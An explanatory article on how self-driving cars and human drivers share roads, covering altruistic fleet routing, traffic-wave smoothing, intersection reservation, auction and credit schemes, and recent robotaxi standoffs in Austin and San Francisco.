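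The study's theory explains how this can happen. Suppose that human drivers keep two seconds behind any vehicle, while self-driving cars keep two seconds behind human drivers but only one behind each other. On a two-lane road, 1,800 cars of each kind pass every hour. If the two kinds alternate, every gap is two seconds and both lanes are full. If each kind keeps to its own lane, the human drivers fill theirs, but the self-driving cars need only half of the other. This frees a quarter of the road, which both groups can use to drive faster.

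Chen and colleagues call the free space the cooperation surplus:

s = 1 − p₁ − p₂

Here p₁ and p₂ are the shares of the road that the two groups need, when separated, to travel as fast as they would in mixed traffic. In the example, s = 1 − 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.25. If self-driving cars stayed two seconds behind every car, each group would need half the road, so there would be no surplus and separation would help neither group.

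The separated pattern can be a selfish equilibrium, in which no driver can save time by changing lane or route alone, so self-interested drivers will keep to it once it forms. This depends on each car doing better among cars of its own kind, and therefore doesn't apply at a crosswalk, where the pedestrian gains what the car gives up. The theory also doesn't require the groups to share the surplus equally. If the self-driving cars take all of it, they go faster while the human drivers travel no faster than before.

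## Fleet cars that accept a delay to reduce congestion

Chen and colleagues found that when self-driving cars choose lanes selfishly, the resulting pattern can suit everyone. Selfish route choice often has worse results, because each driver takes the road that is quicker for her and ignores the delay she adds for others on it. A company that controls many cars could send some of them by the slower road to reduce congestion on the quicker one. But other drivers can move into the space those cars leave, which limits what the company can achieve.

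### Two roads and one unit of traffic

Suppose everyone in a suburb drives to the same city centre by one of two roads. The long road always takes 0.6 hours, or 36 minutes. The short road takes x hours, where x is the share of cars that take it.

If fewer than 60% of drivers use the short road, it is quicker than the long one, so more drivers switch to it. They stop at x = 0.6, where both roads take 36 minutes and nobody can save time by changing. This is the selfish equilibrium. Counting all the traffic as one unit, the total travel time is

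T = x · x + 0.6 · (1 − x)

At x = 0.6, the total is 0.36 + 0.24 = 0.6. The lowest possible total, at x = 0.3, is 0.51, which is 15% less. Selfish drivers won't keep to that split, because the short road would then take only 18 minutes and everyone on the long road would want to switch.

Now suppose that some of the cars cooperate by always taking the long road.

| Cooperative share | Share on the short road | Time for selfish drivers | Time for cooperative cars | Total |
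|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 60% | 0.6 | – | 0.60 |
| 20% | 60% | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.60 |
| 40% | 60% | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.60 |
| 50% | 50% | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.55 |
| 70% | 30% | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.51 |

Cooperative cars do not reduce congestion until they make up more than 40% of traffic. In the selfish equilibrium, 40% of drivers already take the long road, and each cooperative car that goes there allows one of them to move to the short road. The short road begins to empty only when no selfish drivers are left on the long road. Above 70%, any additional cooperative cars should use the short road, because sending them the long way would leave the short road underused.

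When half the cars cooperate, the total falls to 0.55, and the whole gain goes to the selfish drivers, who arrive six minutes earlier than before. The cooperative cars still take 36 minutes, as they would have if everyone had been selfish, even though the other road is now quicker. Switching to that road would save a cooperative car 6 minutes per trip when half the cars cooperate and 18 minutes when 70% do, so the temptation to defect grows as more cars cooperate.

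### Thresholds at freeway ramps

Wang, He and Li (2026), in *When Altruism Meets Autonomy*, found the same pattern at weaving ramps, stretches of freeway where an exit closely follows an entrance and cars joining cross the paths of cars leaving. A driver going straight on in the lane beside the ramps can either stay there and put up with the merging or move one lane over to avoid it.

In the model, each option becomes slower as more drivers choose it. If x is the share who stay, staying costs K₁x + B₁ and moving over costs K₂(1 − x) + B₂, where the constants depend on the ramp and the surrounding traffic. Selfish drivers settle where the two costs are equal. In the cases Wang and colleagues study, this means that too many of them move over, so a central controller tells the self-driving cars to stay. Total delay doesn't begin to fall until the self-driving share exceeds

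p₁ = (K₂ + B₂ − B₁) / (K₁ + K₂)

which is the share of drivers who would have stayed anyway. The two-road example fits this formula, with the long road as the option of staying. Its constants are K₁ = 0, B₁ = 0.6, K₂ = 1 and B₂ = 0, which give a threshold of 0.4.

In the paper's main numerical example, total delay stays flat until about 60% of the cars are self-driving, then falls to its minimum at about 70%. Below 60%, when a fleet car stays in its lane, human drivers respond by moving over themselves. Both percentages are shares of the through traffic in one lane, so the fleet's share of the whole freeway could be lower.

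The researchers fitted their cost formulas to 415 runs of a traffic simulator and checked them against 320 more. When they changed speed limits, following distances or drivers' aggressiveness, the average prediction error never exceeded 11%. But the formulas suit freely moving traffic and don't represent queues, which is a serious limitation in a study of congestion. No one has checked the thresholds against drivers on a real ramp either.

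An earlier model, in *Employing Altruistic Vehicles at On-ramps to Improve the Social Traffic Conditions* (Li, Brown and Horowitz, 2021), covers an entrance with no exit nearby. Too few selfish drivers move over to make room for joining traffic, so the altruistic cars do it. Again, they have no effect until they outnumber the drivers who would have moved over anyway. Under the paper's formulas, with the settings used for its plots, this threshold is 54% and the best result requires 60%. Reaching 60% reduces total delay by only about 0.9%.

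In the same model, cars can reduce congestion without being completely selfless. Each cooperative car minimises a mixture of its own delay and the total extra delay its choice causes, with a weight β between 0 and 1 on the second part. In the two-road example with β = 0.5, cooperative cars leave the short road until x = 0.4, provided that at least 60% of cars cooperate. The total delay is then 0.52, which achieves almost 90% of the possible saving.

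### What mixed motives change

Some drivers are more selfish than others, and companies may program their cars differently. Wang and colleagues modelled this by giving each type of vehicle its own social value orientation, the angle used earlier for merging.

Each type then has its own tipping point, the share of staying cars at which staying and moving over are equally good for it. At most one type can be divided between the two options at a time. While a type is divided, some of its members switch whenever the fleet grows, which cancels the fleet's effect on total delay. Once all its members have made the same choice, total delay can change until the next type reaches its tipping point. With four types of self-driving car, ranging from 36° to 90°, total delay therefore falls in steps separated by long flat stretches.

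With mixed motives, a larger share of the cars also had to be self-driving before total delay fell. In one comparison, delay began to fall when about 75% of the cars were self-driving and levelled off at about 80%, compared with 65% and 70% when each group had a single motive. A city that ran a trial within a range where delay stays flat would see no improvement as it added self-driving cars, even if a slightly larger fleet would have reduced delay.

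### Larger gains where roads jam

The savings can be much greater when a road jams. *Altruistic Autonomy* (Bıyık, Lazar and colleagues, 2018) models roads that carry fewer cars per minute once they are congested. On such roads, the same demand can produce several selfish equilibria, some far worse than others.

They simulated two residential roads about 1.3 and 3.1 km long, with equal numbers of human-driven and self-driving cars. Dividing the reported totals by the number of cars gives these average travel times:

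| Traffic pattern | Average time per car |
|---|---|
| A badly jammed selfish equilibrium | 495 s |
| The best selfish equilibrium | 226 s |
| Some self-driving cars accept the long road | 114 s |

In the last pattern, 14% of all cars use the long road, which takes 226 seconds. The rest use the short road, which no longer jams and takes about 90 seconds. As in the two-road example, the cooperating cars are no slower than in the best selfish equilibrium, but they have to accept a trip 2.5 times as long as the others'. If too few cars use the long road, the short road jams again and the benefit disappears.

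A second simulation had four roads, and three quarters of the cars were self-driving. Moving from a jammed selfish equilibrium to the best selfish equilibrium cut total delay by two thirds without any altruism. When the self-driving cars also accepted trips up to 25% longer than the quickest route, total delay fell by another 14%. Accepting trips up to 50% longer brought that further reduction to about 16%. Most of the improvement therefore came from clearing jams rather than from cars accepting longer trips. Bıyık and colleagues point out that their method finds good traffic patterns but doesn't show how to move real traffic into them.

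### When some altruism is worse than none

So far, the worst that cooperative cars have done is to make no difference. They can also increase total delay, as Brown (2020), in *Partial Altruism is Worse than Complete Selfishness in Nonatomic Congestion Games*, proved. In his model, an altruistic car counts a road's cost as

ℓ(x) + x · ℓ′(x)

where ℓ(x) is the travel time with x cars on the road and ℓ′(x) is how much one more car adds to it. The first term is the car's own delay and the second is the delay it causes everyone else.

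*Altruism Improves Congestion in Series-Parallel Nonatomic Congestion Games* (Hill and Brown, 2024) gives an example of how this can go wrong. Two units of traffic share three roads. The slow road always takes 2, the middle road takes x, where x is the amount of traffic on it, and the good road always takes 1. One of the two units is not allowed to use the good road.

If everyone is selfish, these restricted cars take the middle road and the others take the good road. Each car takes 1, and the total is 2. Now make the restricted cars altruistic. On the middle road, they count their own delay of 1 plus another 1 for the delay they cause, which equals the slow road's 2. If they take the slow road, the selfish drivers can move from the good road to the middle road, where they still take 1. The total rises to 3, and nobody is better off. (The altruistic cars are indifferent here, but they would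 definitely choose the slow road if it took slightly less than 2.)

This is the worst possible increase when travel times rise in a straight line with traffic. For networks built by joining roads end to end or side by side, Brown showed that total delay with a selfish share r is at most

1 + min(r, 1 − r)

times the delay with everyone selfish. The limit is 1.5 when half the cars are altruistic and 1.1 when a tenth are. Steeper delays raise it, and if travel time grows with the fourth power of traffic, an even split can triple the total. The risk is therefore greatest in the middle of a transition from selfish to altruistic cars.

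Hill and Brown proved that in networks of this kind, adding altruistic cars never increases total delay if everyone may use every road and combine connecting stretches freely. If a rule prevents some combinations, such as a ban on turning from one road into another, total delay can rise even when all cars are altruistic. In their example of such a network, it rises from 4 to 5. The two-road example has no restrictions, so cooperation there may fail to reduce total delay but cannot increase it.

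Self-driving fleets often face restrictions that other drivers don't. A regulator can limit where a fleet drives, and a company may keep its cars off roads it hasn't mapped. These restrictions alone wouldn't make a considerate Waymo worsen traffic, since the harm also requires a certain road layout and a large share of altruistic cars. A company can reduce the risk by coordinating its cars. In Hill and Brown's example, each altruistic car chooses its route separately, without accounting for the selfish drivers who will fill the space it leaves. A dispatcher who foresaw this would leave the cars on the middle road.

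### Smoothing stop-and-go traffic

A few cars may be enough to reduce congestion if they change how they drive rather than which route they take. A car that leaves a larger gap and holds a steady speed can absorb a stop-and-go wave, so the drivers behind it don't have to brake.

Raphael Stern and colleagues published field experiments in 2018 in which more than 20 cars drove around a single-lane circular track. Stop-and-go waves appeared even though nothing blocked the road. Controlling the speed of one car was enough to damp them. The drivers braked less, and fuel consumption fell by up to about 40%.

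The track had one lane, so nobody could overtake the controlled car or cut in ahead of it. This is a major difference from the two-road example, where selfish drivers cancelled the benefit by moving into the free space. Suppose the traffic ahead alternates between 20 seconds at 60 km/h and 20 seconds at a standstill. A car that follows at a steady 30 km/h covers the same distance in each cycle and loses no time overall, but the gap in front of it grows by up to 167 metres before it closes again. On a freeway, other drivers will be tempted to move into that gap. If five of them do and each takes up two seconds of road, the car loses 10 seconds and has to rebuild the gap.

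In the largest test on an open road, in November 2022, a research consortium called CIRCLES put 100 cars into rush-hour traffic on Interstate 24 near Nashville. Software adjusted the cars' speed while people steered. Roadside cameras recorded the surrounding traffic, and researchers estimated each vehicle's fuel use from its movements. Drivers closer behind a controlled car appeared to use less fuel on average.

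This evidence is encouraging but weaker than the track experiment's. Rush-hour traffic varies by day and lane, and the researchers could not rerun the same morning without their cars. Drivers who stay behind a steady car may also be calmer than those who overtake it. Simulations also support smoothing. In one cited by Wang and colleagues, a 5% to 10% share of self-driving cars raised average speeds and suppressed waves. For a small fleet, smoothing looks far more promising than taking slower routes.

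### Who should take the slow road?

The best candidates are cars with nobody aboard. Waymo's cars often drive empty, so the company could send many of them on longer routes without delaying a passenger. The detours would still use energy and working time, and a car on its way to a pick-up has a customer waiting. Empty cars returning to a depot are therefore the most suitable.

A company would also have to choose which passengers to delay. Always sending the cheapest rides the long way would put most of the burden on people with less money. Taking turns would spread it more evenly, but a passenger with a train to catch loses more from an 18-minute delay than one with a free afternoon. The company could ask passengers when they book whether they would accept a slower route. De Melo's experiments on programming a car in advance suggest that some would agree, but the complaints from robotaxi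 riders whose cars kept letting others go first suggest that passengers may lose patience during the trip. Asking also avoids deceiving passengers, who have paid for a ride and would reasonably expect to know that their car is deliberately taking the slower road.

Bıyık and colleagues imagine passengers who accept a trip 20% longer than the quickest route in exchange for a cheaper ride. In their Los Angeles example, a passenger would spend 30 minutes on the 405 freeway instead of 25 on a canyon road. They assume this willingness rather than measure it, so we don't know how large a discount people would want.

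In the two-road example, the discount could cost the company far more than the scheme is worth. Suppose an hour is worth $20 to everyone and 70 of every 100 cars cooperate. Passengers in those 70 cars lose nothing compared with the selfish equilibrium, so they need no compensation. But they can see that the short road now takes 18 minutes less, and may want $6 each to forgo it. The company would then pay $420, whereas all 100 cars together save only nine hours, worth $180. The people who gained would be other companies' customers and people driving their own cars.

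A $6 toll on the short road would charge the drivers who gain, and would lead drivers to the best split without any car being altruistic, because 18 minutes plus $6 is as bad for them as 36 minutes. If the authority shared the revenue equally among all 100 drivers, each would get $1.80 and be better off than in the selfish equilibrium. However, Brown notes that such tolls are no longer guaranteed to work when people value time and money differently. If some drivers ignore the toll, it can do the same harm as partial altruism. A toll is also hardest on drivers with little money, who may value an hour at much less than $20 only because they can't spare more.

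### Why a large fleet has a reason to cooperate

A driver who joins a busy road slows everyone on it but feels only her own delay. If a company owns a third of the cars on that road, about a third of the delay each of its cars causes to others falls on the company's own fleet. The larger its share of the cars, the more reason the company has to reduce congestion, even if it cares only about its own fleet.

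Suppose one company controls part of the traffic on the two roads and the other drivers are selfish. The table compares the total travel time when the company minimises only its own cars' time with the total when it minimises everyone's.

| Company's share of traffic | Total if it minimises its own cars' time | Total if it minimises everyone's time |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0.600 | 0.600 |
| 50% | 0.573 | 0.550 |
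| 70% | 0.533 | 0.510 |
| 100% | 0.510 | 0.510 |

A self-interested company that controls half the traffic sends 5% of all cars down the short road and the other 45% down the long one. It limits its cars on the short road because each extra one would slow those already there. If it controlled all the traffic, its interest would be the same as the public's. Two rival companies with half the traffic each would come close to the best result for the public, with a total of 0.52. In this example, the main obstacle is therefore the drivers outside any fleet, and competition between a few companies does little harm.

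At the weaving ramp, the fleet's costs give it less reason to cooperate. Wang and colleagues report that a fully altruistic fleet's cost rises while the fleet is reducing total delay, and starts to fall only after total delay reaches its minimum, at a fleet share of about 70%. The curve is only a rough guide, because the formula given for this cost multiplies it by the fleet's share, which would make it rise from the start. But a company that had to grow through such a range would bear the higher cost years before it saw any benefit.

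No robotaxi company is near these shares across a whole city. Even in San Francisco, Waymo's fleet is a small part of the traffic, and a company with 1% of the cars on a road bears only about 1% of the delay its cars cause. A company's share can be much higher for a short time in one place, such as the street outside a stadium after a concert. Most of the cars that a badly placed robotaxi delays there may belong to the same company, which then has a commercial reason to make its cars give way to one another.

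## Sharing an intersection: reservations, swaps, payments and credits

A company can decide which of its own cars goes first, but many of the cars that meet at a crossing have different owners. Suppose two driverless cars on different streets reach a crossing without signals, car A a fraction of a second before car B. If A goes first, its left turn will block B for 6 seconds. If B goes first, it will drive straight on and block A for 4 seconds. Engineers have proposed several ways for software to decide which car goes first, from a simple booking system to an auction.

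### Booking a slot

Dresner and Stone (2008), in *A Multiagent Approach to Autonomous Intersection Management*, proposed a crossing that cars book in advance. As Dresner (2008) explains in *Extended Thesis Abstract for Doctoral Mentoring Program*, a controller at the crossing divides it into a grid of tiles, and approaching cars "call ahead" to reserve them. *A Market-Inspired Approach for Intersection Management in Urban Road Traffic Networks* (2014) sets out how the controller handles a request. In outline:

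1. The car sends its identity, the time it expects to arrive and the path it wants to take.
2. The controller deletes any earlier booking by the same car.
3. It simulates the car's path and works out which tiles the car would occupy at each moment.
4. If another car has already booked one of those tiles for the same moment, the controller rejects the request, and the car slows down and asks again. The controller also turns away cars further back on that approach, since they can't get past the blocked one.
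5. Otherwise, it books the tiles and confirms.

If two cars want the same tiles, the one that asked first gets them. So A goes first, and B's requests fail until it asks for a slot 6 seconds later. The survey *Autonomous and Semi-Autonomous Intersection Management* (2020) also describes coarser systems that admit one car at a time to the whole crossing, and others that reserve only the points where paths conflict.

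Reservations reduce delay mainly by letting a car drive straight through an empty intersection, where a red light would make it wait. Fajardo, Au and colleagues found in a detailed traffic simulation that reservations reduced delay significantly compared with a traffic signal. *Legal and ethical implications of applications based on agreement technologies* (2024) describes the reduction in Dresner and Stone's simulations as drastic, provided that every vehicle drives itself and traffic is balanced.

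On busy roads, granting reservations strictly in order of arrival can let fewer cars through than a traffic signal would. Suppose cars from the same street can cross 2 seconds apart, but cars from different streets must cross 3 seconds apart. If cars arrive alternately from two streets, the reservation system can let through 1,200 an hour. A signal that lets through ten cars from each street in turn, with the same gaps, can handle about 1,700. If 1,500 cars arrive every hour, the signal can let them all through, while the queue for reservations grows by 300 cars an hour.

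Human drivers are a further problem, because the original system needs every vehicle to be equipped for it, as Dresner and Stone acknowledged in *Sharing the Road* (2007). A human driver can't send her path to the controller or arrive at an exact moment. Some later systems signal her with a light when she can go and reserve every path she might take, which keeps other cars out of tiles she never uses. Roadside equipment is also expensive. VanMiddlesworth, Dresner and Stone mention this cost in *Replacing the Stop Sign* (2008), which proposes a version without a controller for stop-sign crossings.

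Whoever runs the controller can also change the order. In *Controlling Traffic without Tolls*, Kosay, Saltan and colleagues (2025) suggest doing this to reduce congestion across a city. Their planner makes the recorded request times of cars later on some routes and earlier on others. If A's route leads to an overcrowded road, the planner might add a few seconds to A's request time, and B would go first. Drivers would learn that the route is slow, and some would choose another. In simulations of the road network of Sioux Falls, this closed up to 71% of the gap between selfish traffic and the best possible traffic. In the two-road example from the last section, closing that much of the gap would cut total travel time from 0.60 to about 0.54.

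Nobody can buy a better place under this scheme, and the planner treats everyone on the same route alike. But A's passenger, who arrived first, has to wait because of where she is going, and she never agreed to that. The planner must also track cars from one crossing to the next to know their routes.

### Swapping places by agreement

Cutting a queue is unfair largely because the people who lose their places haven't agreed to it. In *Sharing is Caring*, Buckman, Pierson and colleagues (2019) start with reservations in order of arrival and let two neighbouring cars in the queue swap places only if the swap counts as a gain for both. They measure the gain using social value orientation, the angle used earlier for merging. The angles range from 0° to 45°, and each second of waiting counts as a loss of 1. If A goes first, A waits 0 seconds and B waits 6. If they swap, A waits 4 seconds and B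 waits 0.

| A's angle | A's score if A goes first | A's score if B goes first | Does A agree? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 0.0 | −4.0 | No |
| 30° | −3.0 | −3.5 | No |
| 45° | −4.2 | −2.8 | Yes |

A agrees at angles above about 34°. B's score rises at every angle in the range, so the decision depends on A alone.

Buckman and colleagues tested the method on a simulated four-way crossing, in 25 runs with 12 vehicles each:

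| Rule | Average wait |
|---|---|
| Strict order of arrival | 5.25 s |
| Swaps, every vehicle at 0° | 4.94 s |
| Swaps, a mixture of 0°, 30° and 45° | 4.43 s |
| Swaps, every vehicle at 45° | 4.07 s |

Selfish cars still swapped occasionally, when the new order didn't delay them. With every vehicle at 45°, the average wait fell by 22%, and waits became more even. The controller checks each pair of neighbours only once as it goes through the queue, so the method stays fast when many cars are waiting.

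However, A gains from the swap only in its score. Its passenger still arrives 4 seconds later, and whoever set A's angle agreed to the swap. Human drivers have even less say. Buckman and colleagues assume that the system can observe a human driver's angle, although Schwarting's estimates for merging drivers were unreliable until the cars were affecting each other.

The method also favours selfish settings. In the simulations with mixed angles, egoistic cars benefited more than prosocial ones, although the prosocial cars weren't greatly delayed. A company that set its whole fleet to 0° would benefit from other cars giving way without its own cars doing the same. When every vehicle was prosocial, swaps tended to put self-driving cars ahead of human drivers, because a human driver's booking covers more of the crossing and delays more people. Even if each swap is efficient, people who can't afford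 a self-driving car could repeatedly lose their place to people who can.

### Bidding for priority

A swap compares seconds without considering how much they matter to the passengers. A's passenger may be late for a job interview while B's is going to lunch. The controller can't rely on asking them, because anyone in a hurry, or merely impatient, would claim the greatest possible urgency. *A Vision for Trustworthy, Fair, and Efficient Socio-Technical Control using Karma Economies* (Elokda, Censi and colleagues, 2025) traces this difficulty to a theorem that Aanund Hylland proved in 1980. The theorem concerns one-off decisions with at least three possible outcomes. If a rule for making them never rewards false claims and never misses a chance to help someone without harming anyone else, it amounts to picking a person at random and giving her what she wants most. The theorem doesn't cover two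 cars with only two possible orders, but their passengers are just as tempted to exaggerate.

An auction makes exaggeration expensive. Suppose going first is worth 10 cents to A's passenger and 25 cents to B's. Each car sends a sealed bid, and the higher bidder goes first and pays the other's bid. If both cars bid their true values, B goes first and pays 10 cents, leaving its passenger 15 cents better off. The next table shows how B's passenger would fare with other bids.

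| B's bid | Result if A bids 10 cents | Result if A bids 30 cents |
|---|---|---|
| 8 cents | Waits, pays nothing | Waits, pays nothing |
| 25 cents (honest) | Goes first, gains 15 cents | Waits, pays nothing |
| 40 cents | Goes first, gains 15 cents | Goes first, loses 5 cents |

B's honest bid does at least as well as its other bids in both columns, because B's bid determines only whether B wins, while A's bid sets the price. If B bids too low, it may lose a place that was worth buying, and if it bids too high, it may pay more than the place is worth.

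The payment has to go to someone other than A, such as the city, so A's passenger gives up her place and gets nothing for it. If A received the payment, it could bid 24 cents instead of 10 and collect the extra 14.

Honest bids are harder to get when there are more cars. Suppose car C is stuck behind A, and getting through sooner is worth 20 cents to its passenger. Sending A and C first is now worth 30 cents, more than the 25 cents for sending B first. Buckman and colleagues mention an auction in which cars in the same lane can pool their money. But if A and C have to raise 25 cents between them, each has a reason to understate what it would pay and leave the rest to the other. If both do this, B goes first, even though the other order is worth more.

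A more complicated rule, the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves mechanism, charges each car only for the difference its own bid makes. A pays 5 cents, because C's bid of 20 cents is 5 cents short of B's 25, and C pays 15. Honest bidding is again best for each car as long as it acts alone. But if A and C both bid 26 cents, each bid is enough to beat B on its own, so neither car pays anything. A robotaxi company that owned both cars could easily arrange this.

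Repeated crossings cause another difficulty. Suppose B's passenger will catch her train only if the car goes first at two crossings in a row. Going first at both is worth 50 cents to her, and at only one, nothing. There is no honest bid for the first crossing alone, because its value depends on the price of the second. If B pays 10 cents at the first crossing and then meets a car that bids 60, the passenger has wasted 10 cents.

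### Should anyone be able to buy a place?

*Engineering social justice into self-driving vehicles?*, a manuscript by Mladenović, McPherson and Abbas published in 2016, presents the case for the auction before rejecting it. People reasonably disagree about which trips matter most, and an auction lets them judge for themselves instead of having the government rank their reasons. It also makes them pay for the priority they claim. By contrast, minimising total delay, the usual aim of traffic engineers, counts a minute lost by someone daydreaming the same as a minute lost by someone on the way to the emergency room.

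They object that a bid reflects wealth as well as urgency. A's 10 cents might be a lot to someone who is out of work and late for an interview, while B's 25 cents might mean nothing to a rich person on the way to lunch. Outbidding drivers like B at every crossing on a trip with 40 crossings would cost at least $10. Mladenović and colleagues compare the result to the old custom of making way for people of higher rank. They argue that roads are public institutions that should give everyone equal access, and they would choose equality over efficiency if they had to.

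Solo drivers in several US states can already pay to use express lanes, which critics call "Lexus lanes". Elokda and colleagues suggest that these lanes have caused less controversy than charging for a whole city because drivers can still use the ordinary lanes for free. Manhattan's congestion charge began in January 2025, at a peak price of $9 instead of the $15 originally proposed. The economist William Vickrey, after whom the auction mechanism is named, had worked out the idea for the city's subway 73 years earlier.

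Paid priority at a crossing is harder to defend than an express lane, because B's purchase makes A wait, whereas a driver who moves into an express lane leaves more room in the ordinary ones. Sharing out the revenue, as with the toll on the short road, would partly answer this objection, but a few dollars at the end of the month wouldn't compensate someone who missed an interview because of the wait.

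### Credits that only waiting can earn

In a credit or "karma" system, cars still bid, but they use credits that drivers can't buy instead of money. Andrea Censi and colleagues explored the idea in 2019. *A self-contained karma economy for the dynamic allocation of common resources* (Elokda, Bolognani and colleagues, 2022) developed it into a full model. In the simplest version, two cars bid credits, and the higher bidder goes first and gives the credits it bid to the car that waits.

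Suppose A and B each start with 5 credits and meet three times. (In the model, they would usually meet strangers.)

| Meeting | A's bid | B's bid | Goes first | A's credits afterwards | B's credits afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: B is in a hurry | 1 | 4 | B | 9 | 1 |
| 2: nobody is in a hurry | 1 | 0 | A | 8 | 2 |
| 3: A is in a hurry, and B claims to be | 5 | 2 | A | 3 | 7 |

B gets priority the first time it needs it and gives A credits for the delay. At the third meeting, B can't outbid A because it has only 2 credits left. The system doesn't need to find out whether B's second claim is true, but as a result, B's passenger would have to wait even if she had two real emergencies in a row.

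Elokda and colleagues simulated 200 users who each took part in 1,000 such encounters. Going first was usually worth 1 to a user, but occasionally 10. When users gave reasonable weight to the future, credits were nearly as efficient as a dispatcher who knows everyone's urgency and always picks the more urgent user. Credits also divided turns much more evenly.

Credits work badly if users think only of the present, because they bid everything they have. The credits then end up with one user at a time, and encounters between the others are decided almost at random. Paying the winning bids into a common pool and redistributing them reduces this problem but requires central accounts. Even then, patient users accumulate more credits than impatient ones and get somewhat more turns. Elokda and colleagues corrected this with a tax of 0.005k² on a balance of k credits, which takes 0.5 from someone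 with 10 credits and 8 from someone with 40.

The researchers also tested what happens when some people are in a hurry much more often than others. In one simulation, 10% of users were urgent half the time and the rest a tenth of the time:

| Who decides | Often urgent users go first | Other users go first |
|---|---|---|
| Credits | 43.6% of encounters | 50.7% of encounters |
| All-knowing dispatcher | 68% of encounters | 48% of encounters |

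Under the credit system, people who often claim to be in a hurry have to spread the same number of credits over more trips. This is a good defence against exaggeration, but it also means that someone who needs regular hospital treatment would get fewer turns than her healthy neighbours.

Elokda and colleagues (2025) defend this kind of equality. They prove that in many settings, users who bid in their own interest maximise long-run Nash welfare, which is the product of people's benefits rather than their sum. If two people could receive benefits of either 9 and 1 or 4 and 4, the first option has the higher sum (10 against 8), but the second has the higher product (16 against 9). The product also gives no advantage to someone who says that everything matters ten times as much to her, because her claim would change the products to 90 and 160, and the second option would still be higher. This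 holds even when the claim is true, as it would be for the hospital patient.

Mladenović and colleagues suggest a way to help her. Everyone would start with the same number of ordinary credits and spend them to choose a priority level for each trip, on a scale with about ten levels. People with disabilities or medical conditions would get more of a separate emergency credit, with checks before or after use to prevent abuse. Officials making these checks would have to decide whose trips are urgent, but only in emergencies.

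Money could also still buy priority under a credit scheme. *CARMA* (2022), which proposes karma for commuters at a bottleneck, criticises tradable credits because wealthier travellers can buy more of them. A ban on trading would prevent open sales, but a robotaxi company could have its empty cars earn credits by giving way, then spend them when carrying passengers. This would often be efficient, since an empty car has no passengers to delay. But if the company charged extra for priority rides, its customers would be buying credits indirectly. Mladenović and colleagues would limit how many credits a user can earn in a day or hold at once, which would restrict this practice if the limit applied to companies as well as cars.

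*CARMA* also acknowledges that bidding with karma is hard to put into practice and less intuitive for commuters than other policies. A passenger could leave the bidding to the car, but it would need information on how urgent this trip is and how urgent her later ones are likely to be. How users would learn to bid well is an open question, according to the 2022 paper.

### People without an account

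The four designs differ in how they treat wealth, false claims and cars that can't communicate.

| Design | Does wealth help? | Does a false claim help? | What about unconnected cars? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reservation | No | Nobody states their urgency, but asking early helps | They need signals and larger bookings |
| Swap | Not directly | A selfish setting gains time | They tend to lose places |
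| Auction | Yes | Rarely between two cars, but groups can collude | They can't bid unless someone gives them a device |
| Credits | Only if companies can sell priority | It uses up credits needed later | They can't earn or spend unless someone gives them a device |

Pedestrians fare badly under all of these schemes unless the controller protects their turn. A person on foot sends no request, so if cars have booked every slot for the next five minutes, she waits five minutes. In an auction, she counts as always bidding zero. Mladenović and colleagues point out that people with disabilities often can't drive and so can't get around as easily, but the credit scheme these researchers propose gives priority only to vehicle trips.

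Giving pedestrians accounts would be a poor solution, because small children and people without phones also cross roads. Instead, the controller could reserve the crossing for anyone who presses a button or appears on its cameras, with a maximum wait of perhaps 30 seconds. No car could outbid that reservation. If pedestrians needed 10 seconds in every minute, cars would lose the use of the crossing for a sixth of the time. That may be a lot at rush hour, but an ordinary signal with a pedestrian phase takes time from cars too.

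Payment is the only one of these methods that drivers already know from real roads, through express-lane tolls and city charges rather than auctions at intersections. The results for reservations, swaps and credits come from simulations. Kosay and colleagues wrote in November 2025 that autonomous intersections were not yet widely deployed, so they used simulated traffic to set the delays in their model. Before a city could build an autonomous intersection, cars from different makers would have to send messages that its controller can process.

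Credits have at least worked outside traffic. Food banks in the United States use "shares" to bid for donated food, and according to the 2022 karma paper, they participate actively and donations now move more freely. But food banks bid for large deliveries and have time to plan. A passenger who gains or loses six seconds at a crossing has much less reason to learn the system, and may prefer a rule that lets the first car to arrive go first.

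## Three robotaxis blocked on one Austin street

In October 2026, driverless taxis from Waymo, Amazon's Zoox and Tesla blocked one another on a narrow street in Austin, Texas. The street was lined with parked cars and had no controller to decide who went first, as a crossing can have. The evidence is a bystander's video, which 610 KONA's *3 Austin Texas Cybercabs “Fight” for Position on Busy Street* dates to 25 October, when a Formula 1 race had brought extra taxis onto the streets.

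### What the video shows

World Journal's *誰會讓路？* gives the fullest description. The Waymo and the Tesla, a two-seat Cybercab, were heading the same way. The Cybercab was stuck behind a vehicle parked at the kerb, while the Waymo had taken the middle of the road, where it met the Zoox head-on. The Zoox backed up gradually until a parked vehicle blocked it. The Waymo kept moving towards it, although by then there seemed to be enough room to drive past. The video ends with the cars still stuck.

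凤凰网's *无人驾驶名场面！CyberCab、Zoox、Waymo三车堵在一条路上 谁也不让谁* (2026), citing the person filming, reports instead that the Cybercab reversed to make way. Perhaps both cars did. The two accounts agree that the Waymo kept moving forward.

Neither account quotes any of the three companies, so the explanations are guesses. Some viewers thought the Waymo was bullying the Zoox. One suggested that the Waymo had mistaken the front of the Zoox for the back and was following it as it would any car ahead. This is plausible, because Zoox's box-shaped taxi looks much the same from both ends, and a Zoox reversing away from the Waymo moves like a car driving ahead of it. If so, the Waymo made an error and wasn't putting its own trip first.

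610 KONA adds that the Waymo had driven around the stopped Cybercab before it met the Zoox. If the Cybercab had pulled in to let the Zoox through, the Waymo filled the space left for the Zoox. But the Cybercab may have stopped for another reason.

A similar encounter followed within days. In *Wrong-lane Waymo leaves Tesla Cybercab sandwiched between two Waymos in Austin*, Alvarez (2026) relays a passenger's account of a Waymo that turned right into the wrong lane and stopped nose to nose with his Cybercab. The Cybercab couldn't back away because a second Waymo had come up behind it. This time the first Waymo clearly should have moved, since it was the only car in the wrong lane.

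### Cars with the same owner

Rivalry between companies can't be the whole explanation, because Waymos also block one another. On 6 December 2025, two empty Waymos touched on a dead-end street in San Francisco, and a third, coming downhill, couldn't get past. Residents couldn't drive out. ABC30's *3 Waymo self-driving cars in 'standoff' cause traffic jam in San Francisco* (2025) reports that the third car appeared to have stopped when it sensed the other two.

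Waymo told Zhou (2025) that the two cars had made "minor contact at a low speed" during a multi-point turn, and that its roadside team had driven them back to the depot (*Waymo Vehicle ‘Standoff’ in San Francisco Street Exposes a Weakness*). Futurism's *Bumper to Bumper* describes a follow-up video in which a man in a high-visibility vest backs one car up manually. The other then drives off on its own and stops again.

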